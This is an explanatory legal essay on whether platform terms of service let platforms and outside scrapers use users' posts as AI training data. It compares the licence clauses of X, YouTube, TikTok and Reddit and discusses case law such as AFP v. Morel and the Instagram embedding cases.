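# User Posts as Training Data: What Platform Terms of Service Allow Third Parties to Do

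## How posts become training data and who holds which rights

Users who post text, photos, videos or code on sites such as Reddit, YouTube, X and Stack Overflow usually keep the copyright. They give the company that runs the site (the platform) a licence, or permission to use the material, through the terms of service, the standard contract they accept when opening an account. Developers also use posts to train machine-learning models. They train language models on very large amounts of text, and image models on pictures with captions. Much of both is scraped (copied automatically) from public web pages, often by someone who is neither the user nor the platform. Whether that person needs permission, and whose, depends on both copyright law and contract law, and the answer differs from country to country.

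Common Crawl, a collection of pages from across the web, became the foundation of many early language models, as Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz recount in *The KL3M Data Project* (2025). Later public datasets, including C4, The Pile and Dolma, also contain much copyrighted text. Dolma's creators justified distributing it by saying that its sources were public and that others were already training on them. Bommarito and colleagues call this reasoning circular. They have an interest in the question because they publish a rival dataset meant to avoid copyright problems, but they are right that this reasoning fails, since others may have no right to copy a page that anyone can read.

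In an invented example, Ana, who lives in Lyon, posts a photograph and a 400-word trail report on an American company's forum. The forum's terms give the company a broad licence to use her posts and let it pass that licence on to others (sublicensing). The terms also forbid scraping. Ben scrapes the forum anyway and publishes the result as a dataset labelled CC BY, the Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt a work, even commercially, if they credit its author. Company C downloads the dataset and trains a commercial model on it, though nobody has asked Ana for permission since she signed up.

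### Which posts copyright covers

In the United States, copyright protects a text only if it is original, which means, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright*, that its author created it independently and with enough creativity. Most works meet this standard, but names, titles, slogans and other short phrases do not, even when they contain a clever pun. Copyright also does not cover ideas and methods, even when it protects the text describing them. The Office would refuse to register, for example, a recipe for Caesar dressing with eleven ingredients and three brief instructions, which is about the length of a forum post. A recipe that creatively explains how or why to do something may qualify, but copyright then covers the explanation, not the list of ingredients or the dish.

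The Copyright Alliance, an American group that represents rightholders, draws a similar line for short posts in *Are Tweets Protected by Copyright?* A bare list of the five most popular television shows is probably free to copy, but a thread analysing why people like them is probably protected. Opinion used to be more sceptical about protecting tweets. *Are Tweets Copyright-Protected?*, a summary on the website of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, says that the 140-character limit then in force made it almost impossible for a tweet to be creative enough.

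European Union law asks for the author's "own intellectual creation". In *Infopaq v DDF* (2009), the CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that single words are free but that an author can be creative in choosing, ordering and combining them. The ruling left room for protecting extracts of only eleven words, as Oh, Vrakas and colleagues (2025) note in *PETLP*, a paper on using social media data in AI research. They add that in a later case, *Painer*, the Court extended copyright to portrait photographs because the photographer chooses such things as framing and lighting. In December 2025 the Court restated the test as one of "free and creative choices". It also repeated that copying a fairly minor part of a work can infringe if that part is itself original, according to the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art?*

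The CJEU first applied these principles to a social media post on 3 September 2026. A Romanian teacher had posted a 22-line text on Facebook asking parents not to give her presents, and six days later a journalist reproduced all of it in an online newspaper (Pfitzer, 2026, *Social-Media-Post als urheberrechtliches Werk*). Two Bucharest courts dismissed her claim, the second because the text lacked an artistic dimension. The CJEU rejected that reasoning. A text's length, genre and publication online don't affect whether copyright protects it, unless they reflect constraints that left the writer no creative freedom, according to *Social media posts can be copyright-protected works* by Baciu and Nicolescu-Decsei (2026), who represent the teacher. The Court added that she seemed to have made creative choices, but the Romanian court still has to decide whether she did.

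So in the EU, copyright can protect a short post, but only if it expresses its author's personality, which "same problem here" does not. Ana's photograph and report very probably qualify in both the EU and the US. Ben may freely extract and republish the facts in her report, such as the length of the trail, the height of the pass and the loss of a footbridge. But he copied whole pages, including her wording and photograph, along with thousands of other posts, only some of which qualify.

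### Owning, assigning and licensing

Ana owns the copyright because she made the work. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 2*, the part of the US Copyright Act on ownership, copyright belongs first to the author, though an employer can take the author's place for work done on the job. Owning an object that holds a copy gives no right in the work itself, so owning the servers doesn't give the forum copyright in the posts stored on them.

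Ana has a set of separate rights. FindLaw's *An Introduction To Copyrights* lists five for the United States: copying the work, making derivative works from it, distributing copies, performing it in public and displaying it in public. EU law gives authors comparable control over reproduction, distribution and communication to the public. The EU's 2001 copyright directive defines reproduction broadly, covering copies that are "direct or indirect, temporary or permanent", whole or partial, so a file that no human ever opens can count as a reproduction.

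Ana can assign these rights or license them. An assignment transfers ownership, which the Digital Media Law Project's *Understanding the Difference Between a Transfer and a License* compares to a sale of personal property. The new owner can use the right, license it and sue over it, and Ana no longer can. In the United States, an assignment must be in a document she signs. A licence only gives permission to use the right, and Ana remains the owner.

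An exclusive licence reserves a use for one licensee. US law counts it as a transfer of ownership, so its holder can sue infringers. A non-exclusive licence leaves Ana free to let others use her work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, notes in its model jury instructions that the statutory definition of a transfer excludes this kind of licence. The Copyright Alliance's *Exclusive and Non-Exclusive Licenses* explains that a non-exclusive licensee does not count as an owner and cannot sue for infringement. Platforms normally take non-exclusive licences, so Ana's forum may use her photograph, but if Ben infringes the copyright in it, the claim belongs to her.

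A licensee can pass on only the rights it has, and only if its licence allows this. Under section 203 of the US Copyright Act, an author who gives advance notice can end even a non-exclusive "perpetual" licence, regardless of what the contract says, during a five-year window that generally opens 35 years after the grant. For a post licensed in 1998, the window would open in 2033.

### Infringing a copyright and breaking a contract

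Copyright binds everyone, so Ben may infringe Ana's copyright by copying her photograph even if he never agreed to any terms. Scraping the forum may also break its terms, but only if he accepted them in a way that a court recognises, because a contract binds only those who agreed to it.

Copyright infringement and breach of terms can each happen without the other. If Ben had scraped only trail lengths, he would have copied no protected expression but still done what the terms forbid. Company C can infringe Ana's copyright by copying her photograph from Ben's dataset, even if it never agreed to the forum's terms. Ana would sue over the copyright, and the forum would sue over its terms. A researcher who breaches the terms can face account suspension, loss of access to data or a lawsuit, as Oh and colleagues point out.

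This is why a win on copyright may not end a dispute over training data. If a court held that training on Ana's post needed no copyright permission, the forum could still argue that Ben broke a promise. Bommarito and colleagues treat contract as an independent risk for this reason, and they note that Reddit and X have changed their terms to address AI training specifically. They concede that American courts and scholars disagree about how far copyright law displaces such contract claims.

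### Four routes from a post to a model

"Training on posts" covers several acts by several people. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, called for a separate analysis of each stage, from assembling a dataset to generating an output. Each analysis would determine whether anyone reproduces a work or communicates it to the public, and who is liable.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) concerns a Hungarian publisher's claim against Google over its Gemini chatbot. An Advocate General advises the CJEU before it rules, so the opinion is not itself a ruling. Szpunar thinks that using works to train a language model involves reproducing them, and similarly treats the copies made before and during training separately from the trained model. Szpunar also thinks the Court should decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed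 that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and calls some of the opinion's views on such hypothetical points provisional.

The shortest route is for the platform to train its own model on posts it already stores. The forum copies Ana's post into a training set and copies it again during training, but doesn't give it to anyone else. It needs permission only from Ana, and it will point to the licence clause. In July 2026, Meta used posts in a related way, with a tool that let people generate images from the content of public Instagram accounts. It had opted in every such account automatically and paused the feature after complaints, as Davison (2026) reports in *Muse highlights privacy, copyright issues in AI training*. Generating an image from a post is different from training on it, and a licence that covers one may not cover the other.

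A platform can also sell access to posts. If the forum does this, it sends copies to a model developer, who stores them and makes more during training. The developer needs an agreement with the forum and Ana's permission for its own copying. Because Ana has never dealt with the developer, the forum has to pass on her permission through a sublicence. Some developers sign similar licensing deals while arguing that their data collection falls under fair use, the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Bommarito and colleagues consider the deals an acknowledgement that creators have property rights in the material.

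A developer who does not want to pay might scrape the forum directly and train on what it collects. The developer then does all the copying itself, and again nobody else receives the posts. It needs Ana's permission unless a statute or fair use excuses the copying. Whether it also needs the forum's permission depends mainly on the terms. In the EU, the forum might also rely on the database right, which protects substantial investment in obtaining, verifying or presenting a collection's contents. That right would cover the collection and would not change who owns the copyright in each post.

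In the longest route, Ben scrapes and publishes the photograph, and Company C trains on it. Ben copies the photograph when he scrapes it and again when he assembles the dataset. He then offers copies to the public, which none of the other routes requires. Company C makes another copy when it downloads the dataset, and more during training. Permission for Ben to copy would not by itself allow him to distribute, and neither permission would automatically extend to Company C. Each act needs its own basis, which can be permission from Ana (directly or through a chain of valid sublicences) or a legal exception. The forum's consent is a separate issue, and a requirement to obtain it is harder to enforce against Company C, which may never have visited the forum.

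Some dataset publishers distribute a list of web addresses instead of the files. If Ben did that, he would not distribute any copies of the photograph, and Company C would have to download it from the forum. Company C would then be a scraper too, and would have to consider the forum's terms.

### The questions in Ana's case

- Does the clause that Ana accepted let the forum use her photograph and report to train models, or supply them to others for training?
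- Can Ben, who is not a party to that licence, rely on it?
- What does Company C obtain from a CC BY label that Ben attached and Ana did not?
- Would a French court hold Ana to the clause as written?
- What would change if Ana herself had posted under a Creative Commons licence, as contributors to Wikipedia do?
- Can the forum enforce its ban on scraping against Ben, and against Company C?
- If the forum had blocked automated visitors and Ben had got round the block, could Ana sue over that, or the forum, or both?
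- Could Ben or Company C do without a licence altogether, under fair use or the European exceptions for text and data mining, and would the answer be the same for publishing a dataset as for training on one?
- If Ana's username or her face is in the dataset, does permission under copyright settle anything about her personal data?

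## What the licence clause permits the platform to do

Whether Ana's forum may train a model on her posts depends first on the licence clause she accepted. Platforms word these clauses differently, and differences that never affected whether a platform could show a post to other visitors can determine whether it may train a model on that post.

### The clauses compared

X asks for the widest range of purposes. X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report* (2025) reproduces the terms that took effect on 15 November 2024. Under these terms, users outside Europe let X use, copy, process, adapt and distribute their posts "for any purpose" without payment. They agree that these uses include training AI models, "whether generative or another type", and supplying posts to other companies. The separate version for the EU and the UK, where users contract with an Irish company, has the same "for any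 purpose" grant. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, found that X's terms dated 9 October 2026 still included the training wording.

TikTok's licence also explicitly covers training, but it lists its purposes. The US terms of 22 January 2026, reproduced in TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), cover running and improving the platform and "developing new technologies", including machine learning models. The licence is subject to the user's platform settings, so a setting could narrow it. It is broader than X's in that it covers private messages and whatever a user types into TikTok's AI features, and it takes effect when the user creates or inputs something, which may be before publication.

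The licence in YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) doesn't mention machine learning. It lets YouTube use uploaders' videos "in connection with the Service" and with the business of YouTube and its affiliates. The terms define "YouTube" as Google LLC and its affiliates as the other companies in the Alphabet group. Google can therefore argue that building a model such as Gemini is part of the business for which uploaders licensed their videos. The clause gives only one example of a purpose, promoting and redistributing the service, but the terms define "including" as "including but not limited to", so the example doesn't narrow the permitted purposes much.

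| | X Corp., November 2024 | YouTube, December 2023 | TikTok, US, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts | use, copy, process, adapt, publish, distribute and others | use, reproduce, distribute, prepare derivative works, display, perform | access, reproduce, distribute, adapt, perform, communicate to the public |
| Purposes | "for any purpose" | the service and the business of Google and its affiliates | running and improving the platform, "developing new technologies" |
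| Passing on rights | may sublicense | may sublicense and transfer | may assign and sublicense, "through multiple tiers" |
| Machine learning | named | not named | named |
| Duration | no end date | a "commercially reasonable period" after deletion | "irrevocable", no end date |
| After the account closes | licence continues | licence ends as above | licence continues |

Reddit is among the platforms that keep their rights longest. Its User Agreement in 2023 made the licence perpetual, irrevocable and sublicensable. Reddit has also sold access to its users' comments for training to buyers including Google and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025), which reported the sales when Reddit sued the AI company Anthropic over scraping. The next section covers whether the platform can pass on its users' permission in this way.

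### What deletion changes

On YouTube, the licence ends after a user deletes a post, following a delay of unstated length. Even then, YouTube may "retain, but not display, distribute, or perform" copies on its servers. Training is not on that list of forbidden acts, so Google could argue that it may train on the retained copies. The better reading is that YouTube may only store them, because its licence to use them has ended by then.

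TikTok promises to stop publicly displaying content that a user deletes, except where other users have included it in their own videos. The promise doesn't cover non-public uses, such as training on a stored copy. Nothing in the content section of X's terms ends the licence when a user deletes a post, and the section still applies after the account ends.

American courts disagree about whether a user can withdraw a licence that has no end date. The Ninth Circuit held in *Rano v. Sipa Press* (1993) that the 35-year rule in section 203 displaces state law on this point, so an author cannot end such a licence at will before 35 years have passed. The Seventh Circuit rejected that reading in *Walthal v. Corey Rusk* (1999) and let state law decide. A platform that writes "irrevocable" into its clause tries to settle the question in advance.

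According to Fortune, Reddit said its licensing agreements let it enforce users' "right to delete your content". If so, the protection comes from contracts between Reddit and the companies that buy its data. Users are not parties to those contracts, and the perpetual licence they gave Reddit contains no such limit. Reddit also had a reason to stress the point, since it was accusing a company that had no agreement with it of ignoring users' wishes.

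Deleting a post has even less effect on a model already trained on it. If the licence covered training when the platform did it, the copying was lawful, and later deletion doesn't change that. Training a new model on a stored copy would be a new use, which would require a licence still in force. In *The Author as Revenue-Sharer* (2023), Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia Law School, makes a similar point about Instagram, whose licence ended when the content was deleted from its systems. She observes that such a licence still has effects afterwards if others have already copied and spread the work.

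### Whether an older clause covers training

Express wording leaves an American user little to argue about for new posts. Most of what people have written online is older than that wording, though. The Twitter clause that Ginsburg quoted in May 2023 mentioned neither AI nor "any purpose". It allowed Twitter to "provide, promote, and improve the Services" and to give posts to other companies for publication elsewhere. Ginsburg nevertheless concluded, from the breadth of the Instagram, YouTube and Twitter licences, that many people who post on such sites "will already have authorized" the use of their works as training data. This is a notable concession from someone who was arguing for stronger protection of authors, but the lecture spends only a few lines on it. Spelled out, a platform's argument would need three premises:

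- The user allowed the platform to copy the post.
- Building a model is among the purposes for which the user allowed copying.
- The user could have foreseen this use, or else bears the risk of not having foreseen it.

There is rarely any doubt that the licence lets the platform copy users' posts. Twitter's users let it "use, copy, reproduce, process" their content, and YouTube's users let it reproduce their videos and make derivative works. Training involves these kinds of acts.

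However, permission to copy for one purpose doesn't automatically extend to another. Herbert Cohen owned the copyright in a song and in 1969 licensed it for a film that would run in cinemas and on television. Paramount later acquired the film rights and sold videocassettes. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, Hug (1988) held for the Ninth Circuit that a right to exhibit the film "by means of television" did not include a right to distribute cassettes. Although people watch cassettes on a television set, the court took the phrase to mean broadcasting. It also mattered that Cohen had kept every use that the contract did not grant, as Quimbee's summary for law students, *Cohen, d/b/a Bizarre Music v. Paramount Pictures Corp*, notes.

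*Random House v. Rosetta Books* (2001) reached the same result under New York law. Random House had contracts to "print, publish and sell" several novels "in book form", and it tried to stop a start-up from selling them as e-books under new deals with the authors. The trial judge refused a preliminary injunction because the old contracts probably did not cover e-books, and the appeals court agreed in 2002. Both courts were predicting the outcome at an early stage, so the case is weaker authority than a final judgment. Still, if "book form" excludes the same text on a screen, a clause that only lets a platform display and distribute posts is unlikely to cover training, which doesn't show the post to a reader.

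Most platform clauses are broader than that. A spam filter trained on tweets clearly improves Twitter, and a system that ranks tweets probably does too. A general chatbot that the company also sells elsewhere improves Twitter only in the loose sense that any profitable product helps the business that owns it. For training its own models, Twitter could reasonably argue that its stated purposes were only examples, because they followed the word "includes", and that the main grant had no stated purpose.

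The licence clause gives less support for selling posts to a model developer. The 2023 clause let X provide tweets to other companies for "syndication, broadcast, distribution, Retweet, promotion or publication", all of which are ways of getting a tweet to readers. By November 2024, X had put "for example" in front of the list and added "improving the Services" to it. X could argue that these additions only clarify the licence, since both they and the training wording follow the phrase "this license includes". A user could argue that X would not have added them unless the right was missing. Neither argument proves much, because careful lawyers add wording both to clarify existing rights and to create new ones.

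The platforms' best case on foreseeability is *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney*. Igor Stravinsky licensed *The Rite of Spring* to Disney in 1939 for the film *Fantasia*, which Disney released on video in 1991. Boosey & Hawkes, a music publisher that had acquired Stravinsky's copyrights, sued over the foreign video sales and won in the trial court. Leval (1998), writing for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, reversed. The licence let Disney record the music "in any manner, medium or form" for use with the film, according to FindLaw's *Second Circuit Reversal Regarding Disney’s Fantasia On Videocassettes*. Under Leval's approach, a court reads such words without favouring either the author or the licensee. If the words reasonably cover the new use, it was up to the author to negotiate an exception. LSD.Law's *Boosey & Hawkes Music Publishers, Ltd. v. Walt Disney Co*, another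 student summary, says this puts the burden on the licensor to exclude future technologies.

Leval's rule would help a platform whose clause says "use" without stating a purpose, but applying it to posts raises two difficulties. First, Leval had evidence that a small market for watching films at home already existed in 1939, so the case did not involve a use that nobody could have imagined. A user in 2012 could have guessed that a site would train a spam filter on posts, but it is much harder to say that she could have foreseen a chatbot that writes trail reports. Second, the rule leaves authors to negotiate exceptions, which Stravinsky could at least have tried to do but a person creating a forum account cannot.

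Twitter's clause covered "any and all media or distribution methods now known or later developed". This wording helps extend the licence to formats such as e-books, videocassettes and their successors. It does not settle whether the licence covers training, because a training run is neither a medium nor a distribution method.

Two rules of interpretation favour the user. Under ordinary contract law, a court may read unclear words against the party that drafted them, here the platform. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision in *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), a copyright licence forbids whatever it doesn't authorise. The two rules conflicted in that case because the copyright owner, a software company, had drafted the contract. Reading it against the drafter would have given the customer rights to copy and modify the program that the contract never mentioned, and the court refused to apply state contract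 law that way. The rules don't conflict for a platform's terms, because the platform drafted the clause and is also the party seeking more rights.

How much these rules help depends partly on where the user has to sue. YouTube and TikTok choose California law and courts. A federal court there would follow *Cohen* and *S.O.S.*, and *Boosey* would not bind it. X requires users outside Europe to sue in Texas, where neither line of cases is binding. A platform with a broad but old clause would probably prefer a court that followed Leval, but none of these three has chosen New York.

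English courts would be cautious too, at least where the terms are silent. In *Grisbrook v. MGN* (2009), a freelance photographer had supplied pictures to the *Daily Mirror* for years without a written agreement about later uses. The newspaper's publisher then put old pages containing them on commercial websites. The High Court held that the photographer's implied permission did not cover this use, and the Court of Appeal upheld the decision in 2010. When an English court has to imply a licence, it implies only as much as the arrangement needs to work, and a forum can work without training a chatbot. But *Grisbrook* is little help with a written clause that includes the word "use", because a court would have to interpret that clause's own wording. An English court would not always apply English law either, since X's terms for European and UK users specify Irish law.

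None of these cases concerned training, so applying them to it involves some guesswork. In the United States, an older clause that includes "use" and "improve" most likely covers models that help run the platform. It is about as likely as not to cover a general model sold as a separate product, and a New York court would be more likely than a California court to find that it does. The argument that the clause permits selling posts to outside developers is the weakest of the three where the clause, like Twitter's in 2023, listed only publication and similar uses.

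### Whether new terms reach old posts

A platform that doubts its old clause can write a new one, since platforms have long reserved the right to change their terms. The version of YouTube's *Terms of Service* in force in 2017 let the company change them "in its sole discretion" and bound users to the changes. In *How platforms govern users' copyright-protected content*, Quintais, De Gregorio and Magalhães (2023) examined most versions of the terms that Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had published over two decades. They concluded that EU law lets such companies set, almost unilaterally, the rules for exploiting users' works.

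Some changes to licence terms favour users. An attorney writing in Tubefilter (2010) noted with relief that YouTube's licence for videos lasted only until the user removed them. YouTube could use comments forever, but it later gave up that right, according to a summary of changes in its *Terms of Service*.

American courts have often enforced changed terms when the platform had reserved the right to change them, as Ginsburg points out with some disapproval. But the user has to know about the change. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a telephone company had posted a new contract on its website that added charges and a clause sending disputes to arbitration. Joe Douglas kept using the service for four years without seeing the new contract. The Ninth Circuit held that it did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes and nobody can accept an offer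 without knowing it exists.

*Stover v. Experian* (2020) is closer to the situation of someone with a forgotten account. Rachel Stover bought a credit score subscription in 2014 under terms that allowed for later changes. In 2018, after the subscription had ended, she visited the company's website once. She argued that this visit brought her under its newer terms, which suited her better. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because a single visit without notice of the changes is not agreement to them. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), the same court held Amazon to its older terms with drivers because it could not show that it had properly notified them of the newer ones. All three disputes were about arbitration, not copyright, but the reasoning rests on how people agree to contracts in general, so it should also apply to a licence clause.

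X's November 2024 change would do fairly well under this test for active users. The company published the new terms on 16 October, 30 days ahead. It put a banner on its terms pages and showed new and existing users a prompt in the app, with a link to a blog post about the main changes. Under those terms, anyone who kept using X after 15 November accepted them. X gave notice of its 2026 changes in much the same way, and its *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026) again treats continued use as agreement. TikTok went further in January 2026 by requiring American users to acknowledge its new terms in a pop-up, according to IBTimes UK's *What US TikTok Knows About You*.

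A valid change may still apply only to new posts. X's 2024 terms state that changes "will not be retroactive". On one reading, a post from 2012 stays under the 2012 terms. On another, X only cannot use the new terms to justify what it did before November 2024. Training on the old post in 2025 would then be a new act under the new licence. The user grants the licence by "submitting, posting or displaying" content. Someone who submitted a post in 2012 did so once, under the old terms, which favours the first reading. X could answer that the post is still on display, but X is the one displaying it, and it would be odd if a company could expand its own licence by leaving a page online.

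TikTok's terms are less favourable to users on this point because they "completely replace" any earlier terms of service with the previous operator. YouTube tells users who reject a change to remove their videos and stop using the service. An active user who sees this instruction and leaves their videos up has probably agreed to the new terms for old videos as well. If a user never sees it, leaving the videos up is weaker evidence of agreement.

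In February 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training, or sharing it, and to tell them only through a surreptitious and retroactive change to the terms or privacy policy. The agency had acted against comparable conduct in 2023, when it brought a case against 1Health, a genetic testing company that had widened its data sharing and applied the new policy to customers who had already handed over their data.

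The warning helps users mainly by deterring companies. It is non-binding guidance, only the FTC can enforce the statute behind it, and it concerns consumers' data more than their copyright. Companies that change a sentence of their terms without telling anyone are most at risk. An announcement like X's, which came with a month's notice and a prompt in the app, does not fit the word "surreptitious" well.

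### A post from 2012

Suppose Ana posted her trail report in 2012 and never logged in again. At the time, the forum's licence clause let it use and copy posts "to operate, promote and improve the service" for as long as they stayed on the site. In 2024 the forum added a sentence about training AI models and announced the change in a banner shown to users who logged in.

The new sentence doesn't bind her under *Douglas* and *Stover*, because she never saw the banner and did nothing afterwards that could count as agreement. Reading the forum without logging in wouldn't change this. An email about the new terms would strengthen the forum's argument that she had notice, but if the terms treat continued use as acceptance, as X's do, she doesn't accept them by leaving her account unused. The answer would be different if she logged in to look for an old message, clicked "accept" on the new terms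 and left her report up.

So the forum has only the 2012 clause, which is still in force because Ana has not removed her post. Under American law, the clause very likely lets the forum train a spam filter or a better search function on the post. It might not let the forum build a chatbot to sell to hotels, and this is more doubtful than it is for Twitter because Ana's clause ties every use to the service. The clause does not mention supplying posts to other companies.

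If a platform trains a model on a user's posts without permission, the user may have little time to bring a claim. X, YouTube and TikTok all set a one-year limit on claims connected with their terms or service. X and TikTok count the year from the event that gave rise to the claim, and users usually can't see when training takes place. It is debatable whether a court would apply such a limit to a copyright claim, for which the US statute allows three years.

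Ana could not end the licence under section 203 until 2047, and then only for the United States. Ending it might not stop the forum from using a model already trained on her report, because the statute lets a licensee go on using derivative works it made before the licence ended. Ginsburg, with films and sequels in mind, calls this exception "an immense carve-out". If a trained model counted as a derivative work of Ana's report, the exception would let the forum keep using it. If it didn't, the forum would not need the exception to keep using the model, but it would need new permission before copying her report into another training set.

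## Whether an outsider can rely on the platform's licence

Ana gave her licence to the forum, not to Ben. To defend his dataset with it, he would need four premises:

1. Ana licensed the forum to use her posts.
2. That licence allows sublicensing, or it directly benefits outsiders like Ben.
3. Someone with the power to do so gave Ben permission.
4. Publishing a dataset falls within that permission.

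The first premise is true of almost any post, but it doesn't settle how much the licence covers. The second is usually true as well, because X, YouTube, TikTok and Reddit all reserve the right to sublicense. In the main American cases, the outsiders ran into difficulty because they couldn't show that anyone had given them permission.

### The photographs AFP took from Twitter

Daniel Morel, a photographer in Haiti, took pictures of the aftermath of the January 2010 earthquake. He uploaded them to TwitPic, a separate service for sharing pictures on Twitter, and linked to them from his Twitter account. Another user, Lisandro Suero, copied them to his own TwitPic page. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) downloaded them from Suero's page, credited Suero and supplied them to the photo agency Getty Images, which distributed them. When Morel objected, AFP asked a federal court in New York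 to declare that AFP had not infringed his copyright, and Morel counterclaimed.

In *Agence France Presse v. Morel*, AFP argued that Twitter's terms encouraged and permitted "broad re-use" of content. This, it said, gave it a licence or at least made it a third-party beneficiary, meaning someone outside a contract who can enforce it because the parties intended it to benefit them. Pauley (2010) refused to dismiss Morel's copyright claims, in an order that later courts cite as a 2011 decision. The terms licensed only Twitter and its partners, and AFP admitted that it was just a user. As the National Law Review explains, the sentence about re-use was too ambiguous to show that Morel believed Twitter wanted other users to have a licence. The lawyer Venkat Balasubramani called AFP's position "a stretch" in *Court Rejects Agence France-Presse's Attempt to Claim License to Haiti Earthquake Photos*.

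AFP tried again once both sides had gathered evidence, and in January 2013 a different judge rejected the argument. Techdirt's *Court, Once Again, Explains To AFP That Twitter's Terms Don't Give It* (2013) quotes the ruling. The judge found no clear intent to let AFP take pictures off Twitter and license them to others, and nothing in the terms that made such a permission necessary. Twitter could easily have written that permission into its terms, but it told users "what's yours is yours", which would mean nothing if strangers could sell their pictures.

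AFP also warned that without a broad licence, large numbers of ordinary Twitter users would be infringing copyright. The judge answered that some re-use might be lawful without everyone having a general licence. Balasubramani notes in *Court Definitively Rejects AFP's Argument That Posting a Photo to Twitter Grants* that Twitter's own guidelines supported the judge's view, because they advised against separating content from the tweet it came in.

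The judge did not define what Twitter's licence covered, so the ruling doesn't settle what users may do with each other's posts on the site. It also leaves open whether someone in AFP's position could rely on fair use instead of a licence, because AFP never argued fair use.

A jury later found that AFP and Getty had infringed wilfully and awarded Morel $1.2 million, the maximum of $150,000 for each of eight photographs, according to *Agence France Presse v. Morel* (2014), a case summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb. The jury added $20,000 for violations of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) involving the false credits. AFP had learned within a day that the pictures were Morel's but kept distributing them with a corrected caption. Getty was still licensing them more than two weeks after AFP had told it to take them down. The court upheld the award in August 2014, except that Getty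 no longer shared liability for $10,000 of the DMCA damages.

Morel wanted a separate award for each downstream use of a picture, but the 2013 ruling allowed only one per work. Even if Ben's dataset were downloaded ten thousand times, Ana could receive at most one award for her photograph. The amount Ben might owe would grow with the number of works he copied. However, under US law, only owners who registered their copyright in time can claim these fixed-range damages, and few forum users register anything.

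Ben gives his dataset away, whereas AFP sold the pictures. The court stressed the sales, but its reasoning about whom Twitter's terms licensed doesn't depend on them. X's current terms wouldn't have helped AFP either. They let X use posts for any purpose, which widens what X may do but doesn't license anyone else.

The third-party beneficiary argument has become harder since then, at least in California, whose law many platforms choose. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the state's Supreme Court required that benefiting the outsider be a motivating purpose of the contract, not just a result the parties knew would follow. A forum that bans scraping is very unlikely to have had the purpose of benefiting scrapers. Under English law, the Contracts (Rights of Third Parties) Act 1999 requires that the contract expressly let the outsider enforce a term, or that the term purport to benefit a person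 or group the contract identifies. Ben would not pass either test.

### A right to sublicense is not a sublicence

AFP could not point to anything Twitter had done to give it permission. News sites that used Instagram posts had a better argument, because Instagram offered them an embedding tool, which displays a picture inside another site's article while the file stays on Instagram's servers.

In April 2020, Judge Kimba Wood dismissed the photographer Stephanie Sinclair's lawsuit against Mashable, a news site that had embedded a picture from her public Instagram account. As Loeb & Loeb's *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis, LLC* (2020) summarises, Wood held that Mashable had a valid sublicence because Sinclair, by posting the picture, had accepted terms that let Instagram sublicense it. For about two months, the ruling was the best authority an outsider could cite for relying on a platform's licence.

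On 1 June 2020, another judge in the same court, Katherine Polk Failla, refused to dismiss a similar case. Elliot McGucken had photographed a short-lived lake in Death Valley and posted the picture on Instagram. Newsweek asked him for permission, got no answer and embedded the post anyway. Failla accepted that Instagram could sublicense the picture but was not persuaded that it had done so.

On 24 June, Wood (2020) changed position in *Sinclair v. Ziff Davis, LLC*. Wood still held that Sinclair had authorised Instagram to grant sublicences, but no longer found enough evidence that Instagram had granted one to Mashable. A licence has to convey the licensor's "explicit consent". Mashable relied on a sentence in Instagram's policy for developers and publishers, which described its tools as helping them "get digital rights to media" and share posts through embeds. A reader could take that sentence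 as permission to embed any public post, or only as a description of the tools' purpose. Because it was ambiguous, Wood let Sinclair's claim against Mashable go ahead.

In *McGucken v. Newsweek LLC*, both sides later asked for judgment without a trial, and Failla (2022) denied both requests. Instagram's policy licensed the "Platform" to people who used Instagram's tools, and defined that word to include "services (such as content)". On one plausible reading, this let Newsweek use everything posted on Instagram. But the same part of the policy said that users owned their content, and anyone using the tools had to promise that they had secured all the rights they needed. Failla thought a reasonable jury could decide either way.

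This uncertainty hurts outsiders more than it hurts photographers because, as Failla notes, a defendant who claims a disputed licence has to prove that it exists. Instagram's later terms leave less room for argument, since they require people who embed posts to obtain the necessary rights from the rightholders. *Instagram Embedding Cases Continue to Vex the Courts*, on Eric Goldman's blog, argues that these terms rule out an express licence and warns against relying on an implied one. Twitter's terms have raised similar uncertainty. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Another Photo Embed Case, Another Motion to Dismiss Denied* describes a dispute over a photograph of Bill Murray, in which a court would not decide at the outset whether those terms let a news site embed it.

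Ben is in a weaker position than Newsweek. The forum never offered him a tool for re-using posts, and its terms forbade what he did. Even if Newsweek had proved its sublicence, it would have covered only embedding, which leaves the picture on Instagram, where the photographer can remove it at any time. Ana can't remove the copies in Ben's dataset.

### Permission implied from posting in public

Ben could argue that Ana licensed everyone by posting in public, without relying on the forum's licence. He does not need a signed document, because American courts can infer a non-exclusive licence from conduct.

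That argument doesn't fit the usual test in New York. As Failla sets it out, courts have found an implied licence where one person created a work at another's request and handed it over, intending the other to copy and distribute it. Ana did not write her report for Ben or hand it to him. Courts that don't require every part of the test still require a meeting of minds, which is missing here because Ana has never heard of Ben.

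Newsweek did better with its argument that Instagram had granted it an implied sublicence. Instagram had published instructions for embedding posts and called embedding "an easy way" to add them to articles. Failla held that a jury could reasonably take this as permission, though Instagram also reminded readers in the same instructions that people own their Instagram content. Ben has no similar statement from the forum to rely on.

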